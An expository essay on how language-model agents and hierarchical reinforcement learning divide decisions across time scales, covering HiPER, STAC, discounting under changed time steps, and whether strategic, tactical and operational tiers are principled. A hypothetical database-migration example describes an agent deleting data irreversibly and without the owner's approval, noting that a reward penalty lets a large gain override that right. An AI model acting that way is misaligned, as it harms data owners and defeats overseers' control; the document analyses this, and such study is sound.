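Some language-model agents write down where one subtask ends and the next begins, which methods that search a graph of states have to infer. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A language-model agent acts by writing text that a computer carries out, such as a web search or a command in a simulated kitchen. In 2026 researchers trained agents to write their current subgoal next to each action, so a reader can count the actions each subgoal covers, although the count depends on what is treated as one action.

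### One task at four time scales

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent writes a response containing a command and receives a description of the result, and this exchange is one turn. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, print a run in which their trained agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet:

| Turns | Subgoal that the agent wrote | Commands |
|---|---|---|
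| 1–4 | Find and cool a cup | Go to three countertops, take the cup |
| 5–6 | Cool the cup and put it in a cabinet | Go to the fridge, cool the cup |
| 7–10 | Put the cooled cup in cabinet | Go to the cabinet, open it (twice), move the cup into it |

A modeller could describe this run with any of four base time steps. The last column of the next table gives the weight, at the first decision, of a reward at the end of the run if the discount factor is 0.99 per step.

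| Base time step | Example of a primitive action | Decisions in the run | Weight of the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | "fridge" | About 300 | 0.05 |
| Tool call | "cool cup 1 with fridge 1" | 10 | 0.91 |
| Turn | A full response, with subgoal and command | 10 | 0.91 |
| Subgoal | "find and cool a cup" | 3 | 0.98 |

A tool call, such as each command here, is a request that makes software outside the model do something. Calls and turns coincide in this run because every response contains one command, but not when a model makes several calls in one response or answers without making any.

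The discount matters most when the only reward comes at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this setup in training, with a reward only on the final token of the run. A discount of 0.99 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9997 per token if every turn has 30 tokens, but no single per-token discount is equivalent if turns vary in length.

Training methods differ in what they count as one time step. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts methods that treat each token as a step with methods that treat each full response as one. Answering a maths question in a single response takes hundreds of decisions if each token is a step, but only one if the response is. *Let It Flow* (2025) uses an "interaction chunk", a stretch of the run that ends in a tool call. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) divides an episode into turns, turns into segments, and segments into tokens.

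A command can be an option or a primitive action, depending on the base time step. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that writes "go south". The agent produces the command token by token and then adds a token that marks the end of its response. The reward for the turn goes to that final token. If the base time step is the token, "go south" is an option, whose policy picks each next token and which terminates at the end marker. If the base time step is the turn, "go south" is a primitive action. Similarly, choosing the subgoal "find and cool a cup" is one decision when the time step is the turn and a sequence of about five when it is the token.

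Tokens are also uneven as time steps. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the next state within a response adds a single token, while the next state after a response adds a whole block of text from the environment. This makes it harder to estimate values accurately. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) note that their turn-based environments pause until the agent has acted, so a long plan takes no more simulated time than a short one, whereas a robot would lose real time while it wrote the plan.

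The whole run needs a termination rule too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys the rules used in agent frameworks. Some frameworks stop when the model's response contains no tool call, and others wait for a special call that declares the task complete. In both cases, the model's output ends the run, whether or not the task is actually complete. Several frameworks also limit the number of iterations. This limit is a timeout, which makes the whole run a semi-Markov option.

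### How HiPER keeps or replaces a subgoal

HiPER, which Peng and colleagues released in February 2026, takes the turn as its base time step. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the task, its recent observations and actions, its current subgoal and a list of permitted commands.
2. It writes KEEP or SWITCH.
3. It writes a subgoal. After KEEP it should copy the old one, and after SWITCH it writes a new one.
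4. It writes one command from the list, and the environment carries it out.

A single language model writes all three parts in order, so the subgoal can depend on the switch decision and the command can depend on the subgoal. Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, let $o_t$ be the subgoal and let $a_t$ be the command. The probability of a response is then

$$\pi(q_t, o_t, a_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1}) = \pi(q_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1})\; \pi(o_t \mid s_t)^{q_t}\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t, o_t)$$

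The exponent removes the middle factor when the agent keeps its subgoal, because it then has no subgoal to choose.

During training, a second model called the critic estimates future reward. One of its two outputs, or value heads, is $V^{\text{high}}(s)$, which estimates the reward when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal. The other, $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$, estimates the reward while the agent pursues subgoal $o$. Peng and colleagues use these estimates to calculate a separate advantage for each part of the response. The advantage measures how much better the decision in that part turned out than the critic predicted. Training then makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely.

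- **Command.** The calculation compares $V^{\text{low}}$ before the command with the reward plus the discounted $V^{\text{low}}$ after it. At the last turn of a subgoal, it uses $V^{\text{high}}$ for the later value, so the command also gets credit for the position in which it leaves the agent.
- **Subgoal.** All the turns under one subgoal count as a single long action. If the subgoal lasts $k$ turns, earns discounted reward $\tilde r$ and ends in state $s'$, the basic comparison is $\tilde r + \gamma^k V^{\text{high}}(s') - V^{\text{high}}(s)$.
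- **Switch.** If $\beta$ was the probability of SWITCH, the advantage is $(q_t - \beta)\,[V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})]$.

The advantages for commands and subgoals also include a share of the same comparisons at later steps.

Suppose that at turn 5 of the cup run, the critic gives a value of 8 to choosing a new subgoal and 6.5 to continuing with "find and cool a cup", so switching gains 1.5. The agent has a 40% chance of switching. If it switches, the advantage is $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$, and switching becomes more likely. If it keeps the subgoal, the advantage is $-0.4 \times 1.5 = -0.6$, and keeping becomes less likely. The new subgoal lasts two turns. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the value of choosing again at turn 7 is 9, the basic comparison for the subgoal is $0.95^2 \times 9 - 8 = 0.12$, so the subgoal did slightly better than expected.

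The subgoal comparison has the form of an SMDP update, and the switch comparison is the one in the interruption theorem.

### Where the match with options is loose

Peng and colleagues base their formulation on options but say that it is not a direct transplant.

| Part of an option | Counterpart in HiPER | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation set | None | The agent may write any subgoal in any state |
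| Policy | Choice of command, given the subgoal | All subgoals share the same parameters, so training on one can change how the agent pursues another |
| Termination condition | Probability of SWITCH | Nothing checks whether the agent has achieved the subgoal |
| Policy over options | Choice of subgoal text | The agent can write new text instead of choosing from a fixed set |

The termination condition is loose, as the cup run shows. The agent dropped both subgoals before completing them, but the timing was sensible. It dropped "find and cool a cup" when it had found the cup but not yet cooled it, and "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet" when the cup was cold but still in its hand. Yao and colleagues end an option when a fact in the designers' description of the state changes. If designers had described the kitchen by whether the agent has the cup, whether the cup is cold and whether it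 is in the cabinet, this rule would have put the boundaries in the same places.

The words KEEP and SWITCH are also an imperfect record of whether the goal changed. At turn 10 the agent wrote KEEP but changed "in cabinet" to "in the cabinet", although its instructions were to copy the subgoal exactly. That slip is harmless, but a more problematic case occurs in another printed run, from the simulated online shop WebShop, where the agent is looking for a shirt. At turn 3 it writes SWITCH, but its "new" subgoal lists the same requirements with "bright aqua" moved to the front. Peng and colleagues interpret this as giving priority to the colour, but it could equally be the same subgoal in a different word order, in which case the run had only one subgoal.

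Even when the subgoal text stays the same, it is hard to say how long the agent is committed to it. HiPER's prompt includes the line "at every step, you reconsider your current subgoal", so the agent in the cup run was free to replace its first subgoal after one turn, although it kept it for four.

HiPER also differs from feudal methods because the agent gets no reward for achieving a subgoal. The credit for its commands comes from the reward for the whole task.

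*PaperGuide* (2026) trains an option-like agent that leaves even more to the language model. The agent answers questions about research papers by first drafting a plan and then following it. Its design comes from the options framework, but it does not define the initiation set or the termination function and relies on the model's reasoning for both. The same model drafts the plan and carries it out.

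### What HiPER gains, and from what

Peng and colleagues trained agents from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger HiPER agent succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. The gap was widest on tasks with several dependent stages. When the agent had to find two objects and put both away, HiPER succeeded 95.5% of the time and GiGPO 79.2%. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while the standard methods PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

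These results do not show how much HiPER's output format and its separate credit assignment each contributed, so Peng and colleagues gave the other methods the format alone. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld for the smaller model. In the usual format, the agent writes its reasoning and then a command.

| Method | Usual format | HiPER's format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
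| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER, no penalty for KEEP | | 76.6% |
| HiPER, penalty of 0.3 for each KEEP | | 95.3% |

The format alone raised PPO by 13.1 points, although PPO assigned credit to the whole response as one decision. The last two rows are more surprising, because HiPER did worse than PPO with the same format when it had no penalty for writing KEEP. The penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward each time the agent writes KEEP, to stop it from holding one subgoal for the whole episode. Peng and colleagues give no spread for the 76.6%, so the difference from PPO may be partly chance, but every penalty they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 brought success above 90%.

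This penalty is the opposite of the deliberation cost that Harb and colleagues introduced, since it applies when the agent does not make a new decision. In the cup run, the agent wrote KEEP seven times, so a penalty of 0.3 each time would total 2.1, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The agent could have avoided the penalty entirely by giving the same ten commands with a new subgoal every turn.

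Peng and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as a perfect critic, HiPER's advantage estimate for a command varies no more than the corresponding flat estimate. This helps explain why training is steadier. But the proof holds for any switching rule, so an agent can get this benefit even if it replaces its subgoal at every turn.

### Subgoals that last one turn

If a HiPER agent switches at every turn, it has separate outputs for planning and execution but only one time scale. No subgoal survives to influence a later command, and averaging over the subgoals that the agent might write gives an ordinary flat policy:

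$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(o \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid s, o)$$

The subgoal is then just a note that the agent writes before it acts.

Shayan Mohajer Hamidi, Yize Cheng and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained HiPER on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the penalty for KEEP set to zero. Their paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, reports that subgoals in ALFWorld lasted 1.70 turns on average, and that on 55.3% of turns the agent replaced a subgoal that was only one turn old. Some subgoals lasted much longer than the average, since on another 14.7% of turns the agent kept a subgoal that was already at least eight turns old.

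The agent can therefore replan too early, before a subgoal has coordinated more than one action, or persist with a subgoal that no longer suits the situation. Peng and colleagues added their penalty to prevent excessive persistence, but without it the smaller model mostly replanned too early. The output format and the three advantages do not prevent either failure.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues proposed a remedy called STAC in October 2026. It leaves HiPER's design as it is and adds two costs to the switch decision:

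$$\hat A^{\text{STAC}}_t = \bar A_t - 0.1\,\big(c^{\text{short}}_t + c^{\text{stale}}_t\big)$$

Here $\bar A_t$ is HiPER's switch advantage, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a batch of training data. The penalty $c^{\text{short}}_t$ is 1 if the agent writes SWITCH when its subgoal is one turn old, and the penalty $c^{\text{stale}}_t$ is 1 if it writes KEEP when its subgoal is at least eight turns old. Each is otherwise 0.

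The penalties discourage these decisions without forbidding them. If an early switch has a rescaled advantage of 0.05, the penalty lowers it to −0.05, so training makes the switch less likely. An advantage of 0.5 falls to 0.4, so training still encourages the switch. These penalties affect only the tokens that express the switch decision. HiPER's own penalty for KEEP is part of the reward, so it also changes the critic's estimates and the credit for subgoals and commands.

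### Where two and eight come from

The researchers set both durations by hand. They chose two turns as the minimum because an agent whose subgoals all last one turn behaves as if it had no subgoals. They do not claim that every one-turn subgoal is bad. For example, "open the cabinet" might be a good one.

The upper figure is the limit of 50 turns per episode divided by the average number of stages in a solved task. This gives 8.9 turns for ALFWorld, with 5.61 stages, and 10.8 for WebShop, with 4.62. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues used 8 for both. The result varies widely between kinds of household task, from 5.9 turns for putting away two objects to 14.3 for examining an object under a lamp. It also depends on the experiment's turn limit. Raising the limit to 100 would double the upper figure even if the tasks stayed the same.

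Both figures also depend on the base time step. If the agent could write two commands in each response, a two-command subgoal could begin and end within a single turn, and replacing it at the next turn would count as premature.

### What STAC changes

The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B. The success rates come from each run's best checkpoint, the saved version of the agent that did best in validation.

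| Measure | ALFWorld, HiPER | ALFWorld, STAC | WebShop, HiPER | WebShop, STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Premature replanning (share of turns) | 0.553 | 0.073 | 0.597 | 0.151 |
| Stale persistence (share of turns) | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| Mean turns per subgoal | 1.70 | 4.02 | | 2.91 |

STAC's subgoals varied in duration. Late in training, 27% of subgoals in ALFWorld still lasted one turn, while the longest tenth lasted more than about eight. The largest improvement was in putting away two objects, where success rose from 23.1% with HiPER to 81.1% with STAC. This comparison is rough because HiPER's success on the task varied enormously between runs.

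Each penalty also works on its own. With only the penalty for early switching, the agent completed 89.2% of ALFWorld tasks and kept each subgoal for 4.70 turns on average. With only the penalty for stale persistence, it completed 84.1% and kept each subgoal for an average of 1.60 turns. Most of the gain seems to come from preventing one-turn subgoals, although the experiment is too small to show with confidence that the two success rates differ.

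Longer subgoals can lower the success rate. When Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised both costs from 0.1 to 0.4, premature replanning fell further, to 2.2% of turns, but success fell from 91.4% to 87.5%. As with the deliberation cost, someone has to choose the values, and the best are those at which the agent completes the most tasks.

All these results are averages over three runs of a small model. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on ALFWorld is 0.2 to 16.0 points. A second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, improved more, from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld and from 1.8% to 17.6% on WebShop. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tried only durations of two and eight. They also did not test whether HiPER would do as well with a carefully tuned penalty for KEEP, which matters because that penalty made a large difference in the original experiments.

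One HiPER run is hard to reconcile with the idea that the written hierarchy was responsible for the agent's success. By the end of training, only 1.6% of its responses followed the required format, so the software could hardly ever find a switch decision in them, yet its validation success rate was 81.2%.

### Learning how often to plan

Paglieri and colleagues varied how often an agent plans by prompting a large language model to write a new plan at fixed intervals. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game, and in a task where it had to find a path through a partly hidden graph. In both, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. It did worse when it never planned, and also when it planned at every step, in which case it tended to go back and forth.

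They then trained a smaller model to choose when to write a new plan. The training reward included a penalty for the length of each plan, which encouraged the agent to plan only when the expected improvement outweighed the penalty. Another language model judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans and appropriately replaced 41% because circumstances had changed. An agent can therefore use plans well without finishing most of them, so completion is a poor test of whether a plan was useful.

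Raising the penalty for planning made the agent write fewer and shorter plans without greatly harming its performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the trained agent had begun to plan implicitly, without writing plans down. If so, the agent can write fewer plans while its behaviour remains just as organised, and the text is no longer a reliable guide to the time scale of its decisions. Written plans also let people guide the agent. When people wrote the plans, the same agent collected diamonds and so completed the game, which it never did with its own plans.

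*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result for how often an agent should replan. Its agent did best in the grid world BabyAI when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered the success rate by 14.96%, and the agent took longer routes because it followed outdated plans. But the agent had been trained with a new plan at every step. As in Liu and Jing's corridor, an agent trained that way can do badly when it has to stick to its earlier decisions.

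A time scale can also develop inside a network, without any written plan. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action of agents in a grid world and of a simulated four-legged robot. They then froze each network and added a controller that steers its internal activity, with a gate that determines when to change course. The gate learned to open when the subgoal changed, although the training data did not label the subgoals. When they trained the controller and the predictor together, the gate usually opened only once, at the start. When they forced the gate open at every step, the agent failed to learn new tasks that the first version could solve. All three versions had separate parts for choosing a course and carrying it out, but only the first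 developed two useful time scales. The networks were small and predicted movements, not language.

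## Testing the formalisms against the three tiers

Any of the formal properties that distinguish levels could serve as a criterion for sorting decisions into strategic, tactical and operational tiers. The candidates are:

- how long a decision lasts, in base time steps or in seconds
- the ratio between the durations of two decisions
- call depth
- the power to interrupt another decision
- the power to set goals for another decision-maker
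- the information that a decision-maker can ignore
- a gap in the task's own dynamics, between patterns that fade quickly and patterns that fade slowly

We can apply five tests to each criterion. In the first three, we redescribe an agent without changing its behaviour, by shortening the base time step, wrapping one option inside another, or replacing the hierarchy with a flat policy that remembers the call stack. A principled criterion should assign each decision to the same tier before and after the redescription. In the last two, we check whether the criterion lets us compare decisions by two different agents, and whether it yields exactly three tiers.

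### Halving the time step

Take a driving model with a base time step of one minute and a discount factor of 0.9, and halve the step. A full minute should still multiply the value of later rewards by 0.9, so each half-minute multiplies it by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. An option that lasted $k$ steps now lasts $2k$, and whatever follows it keeps the same weight:

$$\big(\gamma^{1/2}\big)^{2k} = \gamma^{k}$$

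When a new time step is $\delta$ times as long as the old one, the discount factor changes from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^\delta$. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) and *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) both use this rule. Ratios of durations do not change. If the step is halved, options of 3 and 12 steps become options of 6 and 24 steps, and the second still lasts four times as long as the first.

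The rewards also need converting. A running cost of 1 per minute becomes about 0.513 per half-minute, because $0.513 + 0.949 \times 0.513 \approx 1$. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual formula does not discount the first step, so the value of a single later reward depends on the step length. A reward of 10 at the end of the third minute is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ with one-minute steps but $0.9^{2.5} \times 10 = 7.68$ with half-minute steps. They propose discounting from the moment of the decision, which gives $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ in both cases.

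When all steps have the same length, this correction multiplies every value by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same. It can change those choices when step lengths vary. Under the usual formula, a reward of 10 after a ten-minute step beats a reward of 9 after a one-minute step, although with a discount factor of 0.9 per minute they are worth 3.49 and 8.1. Options avoid this problem if the agent can observe when each reward arrives while the option is running.

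With the right conversion, a given behaviour keeps the same value, but the best possible value may rise because the agent can now change its action halfway through a minute.

However, the old actions are no longer primitive. "Follow the lorry for one minute" is now a two-step option, and usually a semi-Markov one, because it needs a timeout. If "operational" meant "lasting one step", following the lorry would stop being operational under a faster controller.

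The designer also has to convert the discount. As a rule of thumb, Tallec and colleagues say that an agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 minutes in the original model and 9.7 minutes after the conversion. If the designer leaves the discount at 0.9 per step, the agent looks only five minutes ahead, even though neither the road nor anyone's preferences have changed.

### Results of the five tests

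| Criterion | New time step | Extra level | Flat policy | Compares two agents | Gives three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration in steps | No | Yes | Only if we can decode the memory | No | Only with chosen cutoffs |
| Duration in seconds | Yes | Yes | Only if we can decode the memory | Yes | Only with chosen cutoffs |
| Ratio of durations | Yes | Yes | Only if we can decode the memory | No | Only with chosen cutoffs |
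| Call depth | Only if counted from the top | No | Only if we can decode the memory | No | No, any number |
| Power to interrupt | Yes | No | No | Only if one can interrupt the other | No, any number |
| Power to set goals | Yes | No | No | Only if one sets goals for the other | No, any number |
| Information ignored | Mostly | No | In part | Only if they share variables | No |
| Gap in the dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Durations, but not ranks | Only if there are two gaps |

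The flat policy is the hardest of the first three tests. At every step it chooses a primitive action and updates its memory, so every decision lasts one step. We could still recover the old durations by checking how long each item stays in memory, but only if we know how the policy stores those items.

In the taxi task, for example, the stack holds Get and Navigate while the taxi drives to the passenger, and only Get once it arrives. A flat policy could store the number 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and drive the same way. Someone who saw only these numbers would find two commitments in a row and miss the longer commitment to Get that spans both.

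The gap in the dynamics passes this test because it depends only on how the agent moves between combinations of state and memory. Renaming the contents of the memory does not change the eigenvalues. Neither does adding a wrapper that is always active together with the option inside it, since this creates no new combinations. But as in the four-state chain, the gap depends on the agent's policy, and someone has to decide how wide it must be to count.

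The criterion of ignorable information does worse with a wrapper. A wrapper can call only the option inside it, so it can ignore the whole state. The criterion therefore distinguishes the wrapper from that option, even though the wrapper doesn't change what the agent does.

### Levels that interrupt and levels that choose

Ranking layers by their power to interrupt can invert a hierarchy. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes a robot called Alfred whose lowest layer constantly ran a safety routine. The routine stopped the robot whenever an obstacle came too close, regardless of commands from the layers above. If the power to interrupt determined the tier, this emergency stop would be the robot's most strategic decision. Gat also quotes Hartley and Pipitone, who found in their critique of an earlier robot design that a low level should sometimes override a higher one.

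In Liu and Jing's formalism, only a task's ancestors in the tree can take a decision back from it. To include Alfred's emergency stop, a designer would have to put it above the tasks it interrupts. The order would then be consistent, but only because the designer had arranged the tree that way.

Setting goals is also only one way to exercise authority. Dayan and Hinton contrast their method with one by Singh, in which a manager picks one of several sub-managers instead of setting a task. Singh's manager has authority in the ordinary sense but sets no goals, and neither does a policy over options that chooses between ready-made routines. A criterion based on goals would therefore count several levels in the feudal maze but only one in an options agent with the same routes.

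### Comparing two agents

We can compare any two decisions by how many seconds they take, but the comparison can mislead. A cargo ship may need ten minutes to turn out of another vessel's way, while a car can swerve in two seconds. Measured in seconds, the ship's turn belongs with a short car journey. Gat measures "fast" and "slow" against the rate at which the environment changes, which would group the ship's turn with the car's swerve. But that measure is a ratio, so we have to choose which change to compare with. For the ship, it could be the approach of the other vessel, the next wave or the turn of the tide.

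Duration in seconds passes more of the tests than most of the other criteria, so the next question is whether it matches what people mean by a strategic decision.

### A database migration

This invented example separates how long a decision lasts from how much depends on it. A company asks a software agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent has made a copy, which has a 5% chance of being faulty. The finished project is worth 100. A full test takes six hours, costs 1 and finds any fault. The agent can then repair a faulty copy from the old database at a cost of 10. If the agent deletes the old database while the copy is faulty, the records are lost and the outcome is worth −1,000.

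Deleting the old database immediately is worth $0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 1000 = 45$. Testing first is worth $100 - 1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 98.5$. Deleting immediately is therefore worth 53.5 less, although the command takes only a second.

The agent also has to choose a machine for the test. A faster machine would finish in three hours instead of six but cost an extra 0.2, and there is no deadline. Once the test has passed, deleting the old database saves 2 in storage fees and risks nothing.

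| Decision | Time it takes | Difference in value between the alternatives | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the slow machine for the test | 6 hours | 0.2 | Yes, by stopping the test |
| Delete the old database before the test | 1 second | 53.5 | No |
| Delete the old database after the test passes | 1 second | 2 | No |

Most people would call the choice of machine operational, even though it takes far longer to carry out than the others. The early deletion could decide whether the whole project succeeds, but the same command run after the test is housekeeping. The two deletions have the same duration and can have the same call depth, so neither measure distinguishes them.

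Measuring how long the effects last instead does not help. The deletion is permanent, but so is a line the agent adds to a log nobody reads.

### What a Markov decision process represents of consequence

A Markov decision process can represent both features in the last two columns. The difference in value is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the amount the agent loses by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The transition probabilities determine which states remain reachable. Deleting the old database, for example, rules out every later state in which the company still has it. We need both features because losing access to a state matters little if nobody will need to return to it, as the third row shows.

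Adding an extra level preserves differences in value, because a wrapper has the same value as the option inside it. Switching to a flat policy also preserves these differences if we know the values of the primitive actions.

Tallec and colleagues prove that when the state changes gradually and the value function is smooth, the difference in value between two primitive actions shrinks roughly in proportion to the time step. If a car makes 50 steering decisions per second instead of 10, the difference in value between two steering actions is about a fifth as large. They also found that standard deep Q-learning methods collapse with very small time steps, which they attribute to estimation errors that swamp these differences.

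The deletion does not change the state gradually, so the theorem does not apply to it. The agent loses 53.5 whether its time step is a second or a millisecond. This difference could separate abrupt choices from small adjustments, but it would underrate some of the adjustments. At 50 steering decisions per second, a driver who drifts off a mountain road over two seconds makes 100 bad ones. Nearly every one causes almost no loss on its own, because the driver could still correct course with the next.

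A difference in value also doesn't establish which level made the decision. Suppose the agent calls a subtask named "clean up", which can only delete the old database and must run to completion. The difference of 53.5 then depends on the choice to call "clean up", and not on the deletion command, because by that point the agent has no alternative. If the agent can choose again at every step, the same difference also depends on its choice to issue the command.

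A level can also hide the stakes if its state leaves out information that matters. In earlier projects, for example, the agent may have deleted the old database only after a test had passed, and never lost anything. A planner that records only whether a copy exists would average over those projects and value deletion at 100. It would then skip the test, and the true value would be 45. Planning with accurate models of options does not overestimate value in this way, but Sutton and colleagues note that planning methods that merge states generally have no such guarantee. Using options to shorten a plan is therefore safer in this respect than leaving out part of the state.

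To compare consequences across agents, we would need a common reward scale. Losing 53.5 on this project is not comparable with losing 53.5 points in a video game, because each agent's rewards have their own scale. Even with a common scale, the differences can take any value, so we would again have to choose two cutoffs to get three tiers.

### Who is entitled to decide

The model also leaves out who has the right to make the decision. The set of actions contains whatever the agent can do. If the agent's account has permission to delete databases, deletion is in the set, whether the data belong to the agent's user or to a customer who has not agreed to the deletion. The two cases can have the same states, probabilities and rewards.

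A designer can add the missing rule by forbidding deletion, penalizing deletion without approval, or including a variable for whether the owner has approved. But the designer has to know the rule already, since nothing in the dynamics implies it. A penalty also lets a large enough gain override the owner's right. With a penalty of 20, an agent that expected to gain 30 would delete the data without asking.

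The right to make a decision also doesn't always depend on how much the decision matters. The company may insist on naming the new database itself, although the name doesn't affect the project's success. SAE International's standard likewise leaves the choice of destination to the user, even when a bad choice would do the user little harm.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers through their screens, comes closer to sorting decisions by consequence than by duration. It notes that open environments mix routine operations with rare high-stakes decisions, and suggests that agents could learn when to think and when to ask for help. It also envisages fast loops for local execution and slower reasoning for changes of strategy. The deletion shows that these two ideas could conflict, because if the fast loop handles every quick command, the agent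 may give a high-stakes one very little thought.

### The case for real tiers

A defender of the tiers can accept that every criterion fails some test. The better argument for the tiers is that the structure of some tasks makes several criteria divide decisions at the same places.

For example, a car's lane-keeping system corrects the steering several times a second and needs to know little beyond the car's position in its lane. The driver decides whether to overtake, a maneuver that takes several seconds and requires attention to nearby traffic. A passenger has chosen the destination, a choice that holds for the whole trip and depends on what the passenger wants to do there. Someone who knew only how long one of these decisions lasts could make a good guess at what information it needs and who makes it, so the tiers are more than labels.

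Dayan and Hinton offer some support for this view. They divide their own maze into arbitrary quarters, but they say that the feudal method should preferably use a natural hierarchical division of the states.

Gat goes further and defends exactly three layers for controlling mobile robots. Around 1990, three research groups, working more or less independently, arrived at very similar designs. Gat argues that the number is not a coincidence, because the layers differ in what their algorithms store:

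| Layer | What its algorithms store | Example from Alfred |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Little or nothing | Turning away from an obstacle on one side |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Trying the next of three possible doors |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Planning a path through a maze |

A plan can become outdated while the robot is still computing it, but a robot that stores nothing can lose track of a wall as soon as its sonar misses it. Gat therefore keeps predictions out of the fast layers and lets the controller store information only briefly.

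The robot Alfred shows how the task can determine the boundary between the controller and the sequencer. When an obstacle was on its left, the controller could turn right using the sonar readings alone. When the obstacle was straight ahead, the readings gave no basis for choosing a side, so the controller left the choice to the sequencer. At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred came second in escaping from a furnished office and was the only robot to complete a delivery task in a maze.

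This is the only criterion considered here that explains why there should be three tiers. Gat says, however, that the guidelines come from experience with robots and their environments, not from fundamental theory. If the environment changed slowly enough, or planners were fast enough, the controller could contain a planner. Alfred also blurred the boundaries between tiers. Its collision response belonged in the sequencer but had to go in the controller, because the motors would otherwise have kept straining against the obstacle.

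The three designs are also weaker evidence than three fully independent discoveries, because Gat based one of them on a system by James Firby, and the group behind another later adopted the same system.

Gat's layers also classify algorithms, and they do not match Michon's tiers very well. A driver who overtakes has to predict where an oncoming car will be in five seconds, so this tactical decision belongs in the deliberator. A commuter who follows a familiar route from memory needs no such predictions, so this strategic decision belongs in the sequencer.

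### The case for labels

On the other view, "strategic", "tactical" and "operational" are convenient names for parts of a hierarchy that can have any number of levels. The Realtime Control System, used in robotics, is a counterexample to a fixed number. Kaminka's lecture slides, *Hybrid Control*, compare Gat's three-layer design with this system, which has "as many as necessary".

Military usage is more flexible still. The U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* reports that a revised field manual now has four levels of warfare because it divides the strategic level into national and theatre levels. It calls the levels "conceptual, without finite limits or boundaries". The US National Defense University's NDU Press (2016) had earlier noted that American doctrine recognized three levels but also included a theatre-strategic level that overlapped with them. The operational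 level also lies between the strategic and the tactical in warfare, whereas in driving it is at the bottom.

This is evidence against a single set of tiers that applies to every agent. Driving may still have real tiers, since two fields can use the same words for different things.

Recent artificial agents often have only two levels:

- *CHMAS* (2026), a method for teams of agents, has a "strategic" layer that sees the whole situation and acts at low frequency, and a "tactical" layer that uses local information at high frequency.
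- In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a language model forms the strategic layer and chooses a skill for each member of a team. The execution layer below it turns local observations into rapid actions.
- *Smart Commander* (2026) manages a fleet with one strategic commander and three tactical ones, for flight, maintenance and resources. It also calls the tactical ones "Operation Commanders", so two of the three names apply to the same level.

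In the first two systems, time scale and information divide at the same place, as the case for real tiers requires. But the designers chose both boundaries, so the match shows that the arrangement is useful, but not that the task itself has these divisions. A textbook on artint.info describes a similar arrangement, in which lower layers run faster and pass a simplified view of the world upwards. In a later version of the textbook, *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* reports much evidence that people have "multiple qualitatively different levels". It cites Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which again gives two levels.

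The car with a lane-keeping system is a harder case for this side, because the boundaries do coincide there. But they coincide partly because of how people have divided the work. When full automation takes over the driver's role, one system both steers and overtakes, so authority no longer separates the two lower tiers, even though the road, the traffic and the speed of each manoeuvre are unchanged.

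In the database migration, the criteria disagree more sharply:

| Decision | Duration | What the agent needs to know | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a machine for the test | 6 hours | Which machines are free and what they cost | The agent |
| Delete the old database | 1 second | Whether the copy is sound and whether anyone still needs the original | The owner of the data |

The choice of test machine ranks above the deletion by duration, but below it by both information and authority. If a company let the agent make any decision lasting less than an hour and sent longer ones to a manager, the manager would choose the test machine and the agent would decide whether to delete.
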